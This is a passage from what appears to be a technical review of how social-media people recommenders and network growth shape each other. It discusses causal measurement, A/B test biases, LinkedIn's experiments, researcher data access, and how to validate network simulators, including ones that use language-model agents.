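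Meeting the condition prevents these failures. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) shows that the best policy then brings opinions to a steady state, which depends on the weights the platform chose. For example, suppose a single user has an inner belief of 0.4 on one topic and is equally attached to that belief and open to recommendations. With the four penalties at 1, an engagement weight of 1 moderates the user's opinion to 0.28, and a weight of 2 leaves it at 0.40. A weight of 2.5 still meets the condition, so the loop converges, but the user's opinion settles at 0.55, more extreme than it would have been without the recommender.

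## Measuring the loop on live platforms

Whether a loop settles depends on how strongly the recommender and the network affect each other, and no platform can measure that strength directly from its data. As in the simulations of mediated ties, the recommender's total effect on a measure such as clustering is $m_T^{\text{rec}} - m_T^{\text{none}}$, the measure's value at time $T$ with the recommender minus its value without the recommender. A live platform produces only the network with the recommender, so the second value is counterfactual and can't be observed. Having more users doesn't solve this, because even a billion connected users form one network with one history.

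If the recommender learns, the counterfactual training data are missing too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, consider a platform that might switch everyone from an old algorithm (0) to a new one (1). In slightly simplified notation, the effect on user $i$ at time $t$ is

$$Y_{it}(1, d_t^{1}) - Y_{it}(0, d_t^{0}),$$

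where $Y$ is an outcome such as the number of ties formed, and $d_t^1$ and $d_t^0$ are the data that would have accumulated if everyone had used the new or the old algorithm. In most experiments, one of the two outcomes is visible for each person. Here neither is, because an experiment that gives each algorithm to half the users produces a mixture of the two datasets.

Every practical method therefore replaces the missing network with something observable, such as an organic tie, an earlier date or a user who received no suggestions.

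### Clicks on suggestions

Platforms typically measure a people recommender by counting how often users click to follow a suggested account. Su and colleagues point out that this count overstates the recommender's effect if users would have followed some of the accounts anyway, and understates it if a user ignores a suggestion but remembers the name and looks up the account later. The count also leaves out mediated ties.

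Suppose users make $C$ follows by clicking on suggestions, and would have made a share $q$ of them anyway. Suggestions also prompt $U$ follows without a click and lead to $M$ mediated ties. The number of ties that the recommender caused is then

$$(1-q)\,C + U + M.$$

The click count $C$ is correct only if $U + M$ happens to equal $qC$. There is little evidence on $q$ for friendships, but it may be large. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (Aiello and Barbieri, 2017) cites research on Amazon estimating that 75% of clicks on recommended products would probably have happened without the recommendation. With $q = 0.75$, a hundred clicks represent 25 additional follows, plus an unknown number logged under other causes.

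The value of $q$ also depends on the measurement period. If Ana would have found Ben herself a month later, the suggestion caused a tie this week but none over the year. In the meantime, though, Ben may have led her to Carla.

### Recommended ties compared with organic ones

If a platform records which ties came from suggestions, researchers can compare them with the rest. Aiello and Barbieri did this on the blogging platform Tumblr, using a sample of almost seven billion follows among 130 million blogs. For follows made after January 2015, they had a log of the suggestions shown to users. They counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after Tumblr suggested the account. This includes some follows that users made without clicking the suggestion, but also some that followed a suggestion only by coincidence. They also studied the photo-sharing site Flickr, but had no recommendation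 data for it.

The median recommended account had about ten times as many followers as the median account that users followed spontaneously. Its contacts also overlapped about four times as much with the user's own. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as finding that recommended ties were less biased towards popular users, but it reports the opposite.

Tumblr's recommender appeared to make users' choices of whom to follow more varied. Aiello and Barbieri formed about 25,000 groups of users who had joined Tumblr within 30 days of each other and followed the same first few accounts in the same order. Within each group, they compared users whose next follow was recommended with those whose next follow was spontaneous. They measured variety by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone follows the same account next and 1 if everyone follows a different one. The recommended follows were more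 varied, whether users shared one earlier follow or as many as five.

Both results can be true, since a recommender can send different users to different popular accounts. Tumblr also reshuffled its shortlist at random, which could produce variety even among users with identical lists. However, the matched users chose whether to accept a suggestion, so those who did may already have had broader interests. Those who followed someone spontaneously may also have seen the same suggestions.

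Mediated ties make the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose 30% of ties would go to popular accounts without a recommender, while 50% of recommended ties do. If a quarter of organic ties are mediated, and those go to popular accounts as often as recommended ties, the share of organic ties going to popular accounts rises from 30% to 35%.

| | Share of ties that go to popular accounts |
|---|---|
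| All ties without a recommender (unobserved) | 30% |
| Organic ties with the recommender | 35% |
| Recommended ties | 50% |
| All ties with the recommender | 42.5% |

The recommender raised the overall share by 12.5 points. A researcher who used the organic ties to represent a network without a recommender would estimate an increase of only 7.5 points. This kind of underestimate is plausible because mediated ties shared the recommender's bias in simulations by Zhang and colleagues.

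The comparison can also exaggerate the effect. If users mostly use suggestions to follow famous accounts they would have followed anyway, the remaining organic ties go to less popular accounts than organic ties would without a recommender.

Without logs, researchers would have to guess which ties were recommended. Aiello and Barbieri trained a classifier to identify them from simple features such as popularity and shared contacts, and it reached an AUC of about 0.80. That is well above chance, but the classifier would still mislabel too many ties for researchers to trace recommended ones individually.

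### Before and after

A researcher who lacks logs can compare the network before and after a recommender starts at time $t_0$. This estimate is

$$m_T^{\text{rec}} - m_{t_0} = \big(m_T^{\text{rec}} - m_T^{\text{none}}\big) + \big(m_T^{\text{none}} - m_{t_0}\big).$$

The first bracket is the true effect. The second is how much the network would have changed anyway, and the estimate is correct only if this is zero.

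Zhang and colleagues tested the method in their simulations, where they knew the true effects. Clustering was changing even without a recommender. For the friend-of-friend recommender, comparing step 50 with step 400 gave an effect on clustering about twice the true one. For the similarity recommender, the same comparison suggested that the recommender lowered clustering when it actually raised it.

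A single downward trend can explain both errors, as these invented numbers show:

| | Friend-of-friend recommender | Similarity recommender |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on clustering | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Change without a recommender | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Before-and-after estimate | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The method worked for same-group ties, which were stable without a recommender. On a live platform, a researcher can check whether a measure was stable before the recommender launched, but not whether it would have stayed stable without the launch.

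A shorter window limits this error. In a four-week comparison around the launch of Who to Follow, Su and colleagues found that the rise in follows remained significant after they controlled for user growth and the day of the week. They also note that Twitter released no other major product at the time. But if the window is long enough for accepted suggestions to change later suggestions, the network may also change for other reasons.

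Platforms that have had recommenders for many years have no recent period without one to use as a baseline. Switching the recommender off doesn't recreate that baseline, because users keep the ties it led to, as the experiment on X's feed suggested.

### A/B tests and interference

An A/B test randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which receives suggestions, or a control group, which does not, and compares the two groups over the same period instead of comparing different dates. The comparison recovers the full effect only if one user's treatment does not change other users' outcomes, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. A people recommender violates this condition because a tie always involves a second person.

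Suppose half of all users receive suggestions and each accepts ten, and the suggested people are spread evenly across both halves. A treated user gains ten contacts by accepting suggestions and another five, on average, by appearing in other people's. An untreated user gains only the latter five. The test therefore shows an effect of ten contacts per user, but each user would gain 20 if everyone received suggestions. The error can be worse for one-way follows, because both halves gain five followers and a test that compares follower counts finds no effect.

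Zhang and colleagues simulated such tests and tried to correct for interference. They treated a random half of users when measuring clustering and inequality, and one of the two groups when measuring same-group ties. The table compares the adjusted estimates with the true effects.

| Measure | Adjustment | Similarity recommender | Friend-of-friend recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group ties | Ignore recommended ties that control users received; count those from treated to control users twice | Effect overestimated | Effect underestimated |
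| Clustering | Use only ties between users in the same arm | Accurate | Effect greatly underestimated |
| Inequality in number of contacts | Ignore recommended ties in the control group | Too low for the treated, accurate for controls | Too low for the treated, accurate for controls |

In most settings the estimates worsened over time. One likely reason is that the adjustments account for recommended ties but not for the mediated ties that follow. Deleting a recommended tie from the control group's count does not remove any tie that an untreated newcomer later formed through it.

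Platforms can reduce interference by assigning whole communities to treatment or control, so that fewer ties connect treated and untreated users. This is less useful for research on segregation, because the suggestions that connect different communities affect segregation most and also cause the interference that remains.

### When both arms learn from the same data

Two groups of users in a test can affect each other even if no tie connects them. Platforms often test a new recommender against an old one while retraining both on pooled data from both groups, so each algorithm learns partly from what the other showed. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They argue that a test should include an algorithm's feedback on itself, since that is part of its effect, but exclude feedback between the two algorithms, which would stop once the platform chose one.

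In their simplified model, user $i$'s outcome is

$$Y_i = b(z_i) + c(z_i)\,M + \sum_j w_{ij}\,g(z_i, z_j).$$

Here $z_i$ is the user's algorithm, $b$ its basic performance, $M$ the number of items it can recommend and $c$ the benefit of each additional item. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s data improve recommendations for user $i$. The value of those data, $g(z_i, z_j)$, depends on which algorithm produced them and which one uses them.

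A new recommender might try less obvious candidates, which would lower its acceptance rate by one percentage point but produce more informative data. Training either recommender entirely on data from the new one would add six points to its acceptance rate, while training on data from the old one would add two. Switching everyone to the new recommender would therefore raise acceptance by three points ($-1 + 6 - 2$).

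In an ordinary A/B test, both algorithms learn from the same mix of data and gain the same four points. The test shows only the loss from exploration, so the new recommender appears one point worse. Brennan and colleagues compare three designs meant to reduce this error. The table applies their formulas to the example, with users split equally between the arms.

| Design | How it works | Estimate (true effect +3) | Main cost |
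|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Both algorithms train on all data | −1 | Symbiosis bias |
| Cluster-randomised | Similar users get the same algorithm | +2, if a quarter of learning crosses clusters | Less precise; depends on good clusters |
| Data-diverted | Each algorithm trains only on its own users' data | +1 | Each algorithm has half the data |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Data and items are both split between the arms | +1, if both algorithms lose equally from having fewer items | Half the data and half the items |

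The two diverted designs still underestimate the benefit because half a platform's users produce less data than all of them would. The problem is greater if the arms differ in size, because a good algorithm might look poor in a small treatment group only because it has little data to learn from. One remedy is to compare two equally small arms and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items, with ten new items arriving at each step. They compared algorithms in pairs, including one that recommended at random and two that learned from past choices. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three alternative designs reduced the bias. In the main setting, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, the reverse of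 the example above. The best design therefore depends on the algorithms and on how well the clusters separate users. Clustering, however, avoided the new errors that come from having less data or fewer items.

Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large content recommender. The test assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and a new algorithm showed more recently published content in the quarter that were treated. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries, and it rose more in those whose users had previously watched the same content as users in treated countries. This would be expected if the control algorithm had learned from treated users. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, which compares countries before and during the test, is not rigorous causal evidence. Users sharing recent content across borders could also explain the pattern.

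These results concern content. People recommenders are harder to test because the recommended "items" are themselves users. A co-diverted test would have to suggest treated users only to treated users, which would remove recommended ties between the two halves of the platform and so change the network being measured. Platforms sometimes use a switchback test, which alternates between algorithms for everyone. But friendships formed under one algorithm persist after the switch, so each period starts with a network that the other algorithm helped to create.

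### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A platform may only need to know which algorithm is better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, examine when a test with pooled data correctly identifies the better one. Each algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown success rates, and has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing whichever looks best so far).

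The test ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one's flaw is too much exploration, but it can reverse the ranking when the flaw is too little exploration.

A people recommender might suggest colleagues, whom users accept 80% of the time, or neighbours, whom they accept 20% of the time. A greedy algorithm tries each once and then always suggests the kind with the higher acceptance rate so far. With probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, the first colleague is refused and the first neighbour accepted. The observed rate is then zero for colleagues and can never fall to zero for neighbours, so the algorithm suggests neighbours forever. Its expected loss of acceptances, compared with always suggesting colleagues, therefore grows in proportion to the number of suggestions.

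In a test with pooled data, the exploring algorithm still suggests colleagues occasionally, and the greedy algorithm learns from the results without incurring the losses of exploration. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore does better in the test, but it would do worse if the platform used it for everyone.

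Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual rollouts platforms already conduct. As more users move to the apparently better algorithm, the average outcome across all users should improve. If it worsens, that algorithm may have depended on the other one's exploration. They support the check with theory for common algorithms but have not tried it on a platform. On a social network, the check could give false alarms, because acceptance may also fall when users have already added the best candidates. Their model leaves out this effect because it keeps each option's success rate constant, so accepting a recommendation never changes the options available later.

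### What LinkedIn's experiments established

The largest published experiments on a people recommender come from LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of People You May Know. Some versions suggested more people with many mutual connections, and others suggested more people with few. Researchers from LinkedIn and several universities analysed the results in 2022 to find out which kinds of ties help people get jobs.

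They measured the strength of a tie between members $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{M_{ij}}{D_i + D_j - M_{ij} - 2},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the number of mutual connections and $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the members' total connections. Two members with 100 connections each, ten of them mutual, have a tie strength of about 0.05. The researchers counted a job as transmitted through a tie when a member joined a company where the contact had reported working at least a year earlier. The two also had to have been connected for at least a year.

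Stronger ties were correlated with more job transmissions, but people who form strong ties may differ from others in ways that also affect their careers. The researchers therefore used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment had caused, a method called instrumental variables. With this method, the probability of a job transmission rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten and then fell, so moderately weak ties were the most useful.

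The experiments show that changing a recommender changes which ties form, and that those ties affect people's lives. They compared versions of the recommender and measured outcomes for individuals, so they don't show how People You May Know changed LinkedIn's network as a whole. Because members could ignore suggestions, the estimates apply to people who act on them.

The researchers tried to rule out interference by counting only connections that members initiated themselves from the suggestions. They also checked that treatment had not noticeably changed how much members posted or messaged, or how many invitations they received. They could not check directly whether new ties had changed other members' suggestions, but they argued that LinkedIn had enough candidates to replace any who were taken, and that the algorithm's inputs changed too rarely for new connections to affect suggestions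 immediately.

This amounts to an open-loop assumption, which is reasonable for the early weeks of an experiment, but a job transmission by definition takes at least a year. By then, the new ties could have changed many later suggestions, and the analysis leaves out this effect. The experiment therefore provides good evidence on one part of the loop by assuming that another part is slow.

### Measuring one part at a time

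Researchers could try to combine separate experiments on each part of a loop. Suppose one study finds that an extra percentage point of exposure raises a group's share of new ties by 0.5 points, and another finds that an extra point in that share raises the group's exposure by 0.4 points. One trip round the loop then returns $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ of the original change. If these effects stay constant, an initial increase of one point eventually grows to $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ points.

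The calculation works only if both studies measure the same things. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe this problem for a related loop between what users engage with, what they see and what they think. Researchers have found evidence for each part of the loop, but their definitions and measures differ too much to combine the results. Stray and colleagues propose a set of experiments on real users of one platform, using the same measures throughout. For example, a browser extension could engage with certain posts in the background to show how the recommender responds. The experiment on X's feed came closer to this design for network ties, since it measured follows and chronological feeds for the same sample of users.

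Another approach is to test whether a model's predictions affect its future data at all. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) temporarily replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, giving some kinds of cases a positive prediction and others a negative one, then swapping the two after a while. If cases of a given kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are influencing the data. Swapping the predictions helps separate this influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

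The test usually detected strong feedback in artificial data, but it wrongly reported feedback in up to 20% of runs that had none. It also became less sensitive when fewer cases received the arbitrary predictions. To use the test, a platform would have to show some users deliberately poor suggestions for long enough to have an effect. Ties from one phase would persist into the next, which could hide the effect of the swap. Gower-Winter and colleagues have not tested the method on a social network.

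### What outsiders can see

To study a loop from outside the platform, researchers need exposure logs, which record what the platform showed each user, including suggestions the user ignored. Without them, a pair who refused to connect looks the same as a pair the platform never introduced. Researchers also need to know which version of the model produced each recommendation and when the platform retrained it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether suggestions changed because the network did or because the model did, so they cannot distinguish fixed-rule feedback from learning feedback. Platforms rarely publish any of this.

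Even researchers with inside access can lack the records they need. Su and colleagues, one of whom worked at Twitter, studied the 2010 launch of Who to Follow using recommendation logs from 2015, because logs from the launch period were no longer available. Twitter's data also recorded only the latest change between each pair of users, so they estimated follow dates from a copy of the network made a year after the launch. LinkedIn has released code and aggregated data from its experiments, but it decides who may see individual records.

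Public data has also become harder to access. X ended free academic access to its programming interface in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

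The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a possible way around these barriers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. These include services from Meta, X, LinkedIn and TikTok and, since August 2026, Reddit (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions can request publicly available data, and those whom a national regulator has vetted can also request data that are not public (European Commission, 2025).

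The second route could in principle cover exposure logs. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists metadata and change logs among the documentation that platforms must provide with such data. A change log might help researchers date changes in a recommender, although nothing in HAKOM's description requires it to list retrainings. Research under Article 40 must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as discrimination or harm to elections. A study of whether a recommender reduces a minority's visibility would probably meet this requirement more easily than a general study of how networks grow.

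Researchers have been able to request non-public data since October 2025, but the process has been slow. An EU official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained data. On 19 May, regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

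The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's request for data from TikTok. The team applied on the day the portal opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The regulator rejected the request on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or explained fully enough that they were independent of commercial interests.

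Bluesky is far more open, because its follows, likes and reposts are public. These records made it possible to trace follows to starter packs and to measure how often a reaction to a stranger's post led to a follow. But the exposure log is still missing, because the public records don't include what appeared on users' screens. Bluesky also lets outsiders run their own feeds. Researchers who did so could record when they retrained their feed and what it served, though only for people who chose to use it.

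Even complete logs would describe only the network that formed. Article 40 covers access to data, so new experiments still require a platform's cooperation or, as in the study of X, participants whom the researchers recruit and pay. A few thousand participants can be enough to show how a recommender affects individuals, but they are too few to show how a whole network would have grown under a different recommender.

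## Simulating the whole loop and checking the simulator

A simulation can grow the same network again under a different recommender, which no live platform can do. But its users are invented, so the comparison is only as good as the rules that decide whom they follow. Koley and Digrajkar built a simulator that models nearly the whole loop, with posts, organic follows and a recommender that retrains. They also compared it with data from two real platforms, so it is a useful case for examining how to check such a simulator.

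### One cycle of the simulator

Each simulated user has a vector of interests across 30 topics. Casual users post in 5% of steps and enthusiasts in 20%, and a post covers roughly the topics that interest its author. The recommender selects posts, never people. A user who engages with a post comes across its author, and follows them with probability

$$p_{\text{follow}}(i,j) = \sigma\big(-1 + 2\,\mathrm{sim}_{ij} + \mathrm{eng}_{ij}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

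Here $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two users' interests, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. $\mathrm{eng}_{ij}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much user $i$ has already engaged with user $j$. Koley and Digrajkar tried whole numbers from −2 to 2 for each of the three weights and kept the values that best matched follow rates on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers.

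If the similarity between Ana's and Dev's interests is 0.8 and her past engagement with him is 0.5, she follows him with probability 75%. Even an author with no shared interests and no earlier contact has a 27% chance of being followed at each encounter. On Bluesky, only 8.4% of the pairs in which someone reacted to a stranger's post led to a follow within 30 days. The simulated users seem to follow far too readily, which would strengthen any effect of the feed on the network.

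The recommender is a graph attention network that learns to predict which users will interact with which posts. Each real interaction is a positive example, and the simulator pairs it with a negative example, a random user and post that did not interact. Follows affect the model only as an input, because it computes a user's vector partly from the vectors of their neighbours in the graph. It is not trained to predict follows.

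In one full cycle, the recommender shows Ana a post by Dev. She engages with it and follows him. Her vector then moves towards his, so similar posts rise in her feed, and she follows some of their authors too. Within five steps, the simulator refits the model to data that include these reactions.

### What the timing result shows

The main experiment has 100 users and lasts 50 steps. Koley and Digrajkar switched the recommender on at step 10, 25 or 40. Transitivity ended at 0.27 with activation at step 10 and 0.24 with activation at step 40, about 10% lower. The abstract states the opposite, that early activation lowers transitivity. The abstract is probably wrong, because late activation lowers transitivity in both the section on mechanisms and the proposed experiment.

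The effect shrinks as the network grows:

| Users | Fall in transitivity from late activation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 5% (three seeds, not statistically significant) |

Koley and Digrajkar suggest that the effect levels off at around 5% on a real platform, but it does not level off in these figures. It falls by two to three percentage points with each tenfold increase in users. At that rate it would disappear by about a million users, although extrapolating that far is no more reliable than their extrapolation.

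Another, simpler explanation is that the recommender had less time to raise clustering in the late network. Recommendations raised clustering throughout these experiments, and by step 50 the early recommender had run for 40 steps and the late one for only ten. Koley and Digrajkar attribute 15% of the effect to this difference in running time and 58% to ties that formed between clusters before activation. In their longer runs, however, clustering settled only after about step 80, so the late network was still changing when they measured it and might have caught up. Their tentative advice that new platforms start with a chronological feed and add an algorithm later depends on the late network not catching up.

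In a second comparison, which matters more for the closed loop, Koley and Digrajkar replaced the graph attention network with a plain ranker that orders posts by how well their topics match a user's interests. The ranker does not learn or use network data, so it is close to an open-loop recommender. Late activation still lowered transitivity by 9%, so almost all of the simulator's main result appears without the feedback it was built to include.

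Koley and Digrajkar reasonably count this as a strength, because the timing effect does not depend on the choice of algorithm. But for the same reason, we can infer almost nothing from the effect about learning from the network. The effect depended more on an assumption about users, falling from 10% to 7% when posting rates varied continuously instead of taking two values.

Retraining improved the recommender's predictions, since its AUC fell to 0.71 without it. But Koley and Digrajkar don't report the network's transitivity or diversity for the run without retraining, so we can't tell from the comparison whether retraining changes which ties form.

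### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data. A model with enough adjustable parameters will match almost any data, so only validation, which compares the output with data not used in calibration, can provide evidence against the model.

Koley and Digrajkar make this distinction themselves, presenting their simulator's close match with Mastodon as calibration and its match with Bluesky, where errors are between 3% and 6%, as a real test. But they also state that they calibrated the simulator on both platforms. If they used Bluesky data to set the parameters, those errors are not out-of-sample. In a further test, they fitted the simulator to Bluesky data from January to June 2024 and predicted the second half of the year, with errors between 9% and 15%.

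The source of the data for the further test is unclear. Koley and Digrajkar cite the Bluesky dataset described in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (Failla and Rossetti, 2024), which was collected from 4.1 million accounts. Its posts end on 18 March 2024 and its list of follows has no dates, so it cannot be used for a test on late 2024 or show how the follow network grew day by day. For Mastodon, they cite *Follow the "Mastodon"* (Zignani, Gaito and Rossi, 2018), which describes a dataset of follows, their growth over time and information about servers. Koley and Digrajkar report fitting individual users' topics and posting rates, which would require other data. They may have collected more, but they name no other source.

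The sampling raises another doubt. They compare simulated networks with "randomly sampled" groups of 500 Bluesky users. The 4.1 million accounts have about 145 million follows among them, so 500 accounts picked uniformly at random would have about two follows between them, far too few for the reported clustering of 0.219. Elsewhere they mention breadth-first sampling, which starts from one user and adds contacts, then contacts of contacts, until the sample is full. That produces a connected group, but its clustering depends on where the sampling starts and stops. The close match may therefore partly result from the choice of sample.

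The figures for Mastodon also disagree:

| Mastodon measure | In the calibration table | In the discussion of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.230 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 12.3 |

A change from one measure of clustering to the other could explain the first row, because the two can differ widely on the same network. *Understanding the growth of the Fediverse through the lens of Mastodon* reports a network with a transitivity of 0.128 and a clustering coefficient of 0.836. But Koley and Digrajkar do not say that they changed measures, and doing so would not explain the path lengths.

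Koley and Digrajkar use the higher clustering figure as evidence that the simulator scales up correctly. They fitted the curve $C(n) = 0.82\,n^{-0.08}$ to simulated networks of different sizes and report that it gives 0.68 for 10,000 users, within the observed range. The formula gives 0.39, well outside that range, so unless the exponent is a misprint, the reported match does not exist.

Some smaller points in the paper also need checking. It reports 18 combinations of settings, but three settings each for timing, user types and exploration make 27. It also describes an experiment on Spotify as one on Reddit. Given all these problems, the reported errors of a few percent are not good evidence that the simulator behaves realistically, although none of the problems proves that it doesn't.

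### Different mechanisms, same network

Even a perfect, properly out-of-sample match with Bluesky would not have validated the loop, because a different process could have produced the same network. Modellers call this equifinality. *A modular modelling framework for hypotheses testing in the simulation of urbanisation* (2015), a paper on the growth of cities, notes that a model can perform well with mechanisms that are not the ones at work in reality.

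In social networks, different processes are especially likely to produce the same patterns. People who prefer their own group create triangles, because two friends of the same person tend to be in the same group and therefore to know each other. *Triadic closure as a basic generating mechanism of communities in complex networks* (2014) shows that triadic closure alone also creates distinct communities, even when nobody prefers their own group, if the network is sparse enough. A simulator could therefore reproduce both the clustering and the communities of a real platform with the wrong balance between the two processes, or with one of them missing.

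*Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (Peixoto, 2021) offers a partial solution. Its model assumes that a network grows in stages, first through ties that depend on group membership and then through ties that close triangles. From a finished network, it estimates the probability that each tie came from each stage, and selects the explanation that takes the least information to specify. The method needs only one snapshot of the network, but its estimates depend on the assumed stages. It also has no stage for recommendations, so it would attribute a tie to triadic closure whether it came from a friend suggestion based on shared contacts or from a mutual friend's introduction at a party.

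This matters for deciding how much to blame the recommender for within-group ties. In a variation on the earlier retraining example, half of all new ties on a platform come from its recommender, and 75% of ties are within-group. One explanation is that people mildly prefer their own group and the recommender amplifies that preference. The other is that people strongly prefer their own group and the recommender only copies the pattern in its data.

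| | Organic ties within-group | Recommended ties within-group | All ties within-group | New ties after a switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, amplifying recommender | 60% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Strong preference, copying recommender | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A researcher who saw only the finished network could fit either model exactly. The researcher could tell the models apart with a log of recommended ties or by switching the recommender off. With mediated ties, the fall to 60% would be slower, because some organic ties would continue to follow the recommender's pattern for a while.

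Measuring more properties of the finished network sometimes helps to tell explanations apart. In the simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, recommending by opinion and recommending by shared contacts both polarise opinions, but they produce networks with different numbers of separate pieces. But measures of group mixing in the finished network would not separate the two explanations in the table above, because both can produce the same values for all of these measures.

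### Predicting a launch or a switch-off

The better test of a simulator is whether it predicts what happens when the recommender changes. The researcher fits the simulator to data from before a known change, fixes every parameter, and writes down the prediction before looking at the outcome.

Twitter's launch of Who to Follow would be a demanding test. A simulator fitted to the weeks before the launch should predict how much new follows rise, how far the share going to smaller accounts falls, and that slightly more follows close triangles. A model with the wrong mechanism could get one of these right by luck, but it would be much less likely to get the directions, sizes and timing all right.

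The experiment on X's feed provides a different kind of test, because switching the algorithm on changed whom people followed, but switching it off did not. A simulator in which follows disappear as soon as exposure stops would fail this test. A simulator in which users follow new accounts too readily might also fail, if it predicted a large change in follows for every kind of account.

Koley and Digrajkar propose a test that varies when a new Mastodon-like server activates recommendations and measures clustering 30 days later. Clustering is a property of a whole network, so one server provides only one observation. The test would need many servers, with some activating recommendations early, some late, and ideally some never.

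Passing the test would justify trusting the simulator for changes similar to the one it predicted. A four-week launch is weak evidence about whether inequality keeps growing for ten years, and the simulator could still be wrong about retraining if the platform did not retrain during the test.

### Comparing versions from identical seeds

Simulations have an advantage that launches lack. The modeller can run the same network several times and close the loop one part at a time:

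| Run | Network used for scoring | Recommender's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | None | None |
| Open loop | Starting network | Fitted once |
| Fixed-rule feedback | Current network | Fitted once |
| Learning feedback | Current network | Refitted regularly |

Subtracting the open-loop result from the fixed-rule result gives the effect of letting new ties change the scores, and subtracting the fixed-rule result from the learning result gives the effect of refitting. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without a recommender, and Perez and colleagues compared fixed with recomputed vectors, but neither study included all four runs. Koley and Digrajkar have already run their simulator without retraining, so it could produce all four with little extra work.

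For the comparison to be fair, the runs should differ only in the recommender. Modellers usually try to ensure this by giving every run the same seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this often fails. The sequence is the same in both runs, but each event takes whichever number comes next. Suppose the run with a recommender draws a number to decide whether Ana accepts a suggestion. The run without one has no such event, so it uses that number for something else, such as whether Carla posts. From then on, the same event receives a different number in each run, even if it has nothing to do with the recommender.

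Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(\text{seed}, \text{event label}).$$

The label might be "Carla posts, step 12". Carla's posting at step 12 then uses the same random draw in every run, however many suggestions the program has already handled. Some events still have no counterpart in other runs. For example, a newcomer can consider Ben's contact Ana only in a run where Ben and Ana are connected. That difference is part of the recommender's effect, so the comparison should keep it.

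Averages over many independent runs remain valid without this method. What the modeller loses is precision, and the ability to say that a particular tie would not have formed. With $M$ pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_0)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)\Big),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes with two versions of the recommender. Suppose transitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the modeller has ten pairs. If the runs in a pair are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009. If matched draws give them a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.003. A true difference of 0.01 would be invisible in the first case and fairly clear in the second. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that with ordinary shared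 seeds, much of the correlation disappears after the first difference between two runs.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest checking the code of a disease model by simulating a placebo vaccine that has no effect. The equivalent here is a recommender whose suggestions nobody ever accepts. If the network then differs at all from the run without a recommender, the random draws in the two runs are misaligned. Retraining also uses random starting weights and randomly chosen negative examples, so those draws must be aligned too.

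### Simulated users who are language models

All the simulated users described so far follow formulas. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced the formulas with large language models, which take a profile and a feed as input and output what the user posts and whom they follow. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 such users, with profiles based on respondents to an American election survey. At each step, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

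After 10,000 steps, the network had the familiar problems. The average E–I index (cross-group follows minus same-group follows, divided by all follows) was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a political group. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. Agents that were more partisan had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11). Two other language models produced the same broad patterns.

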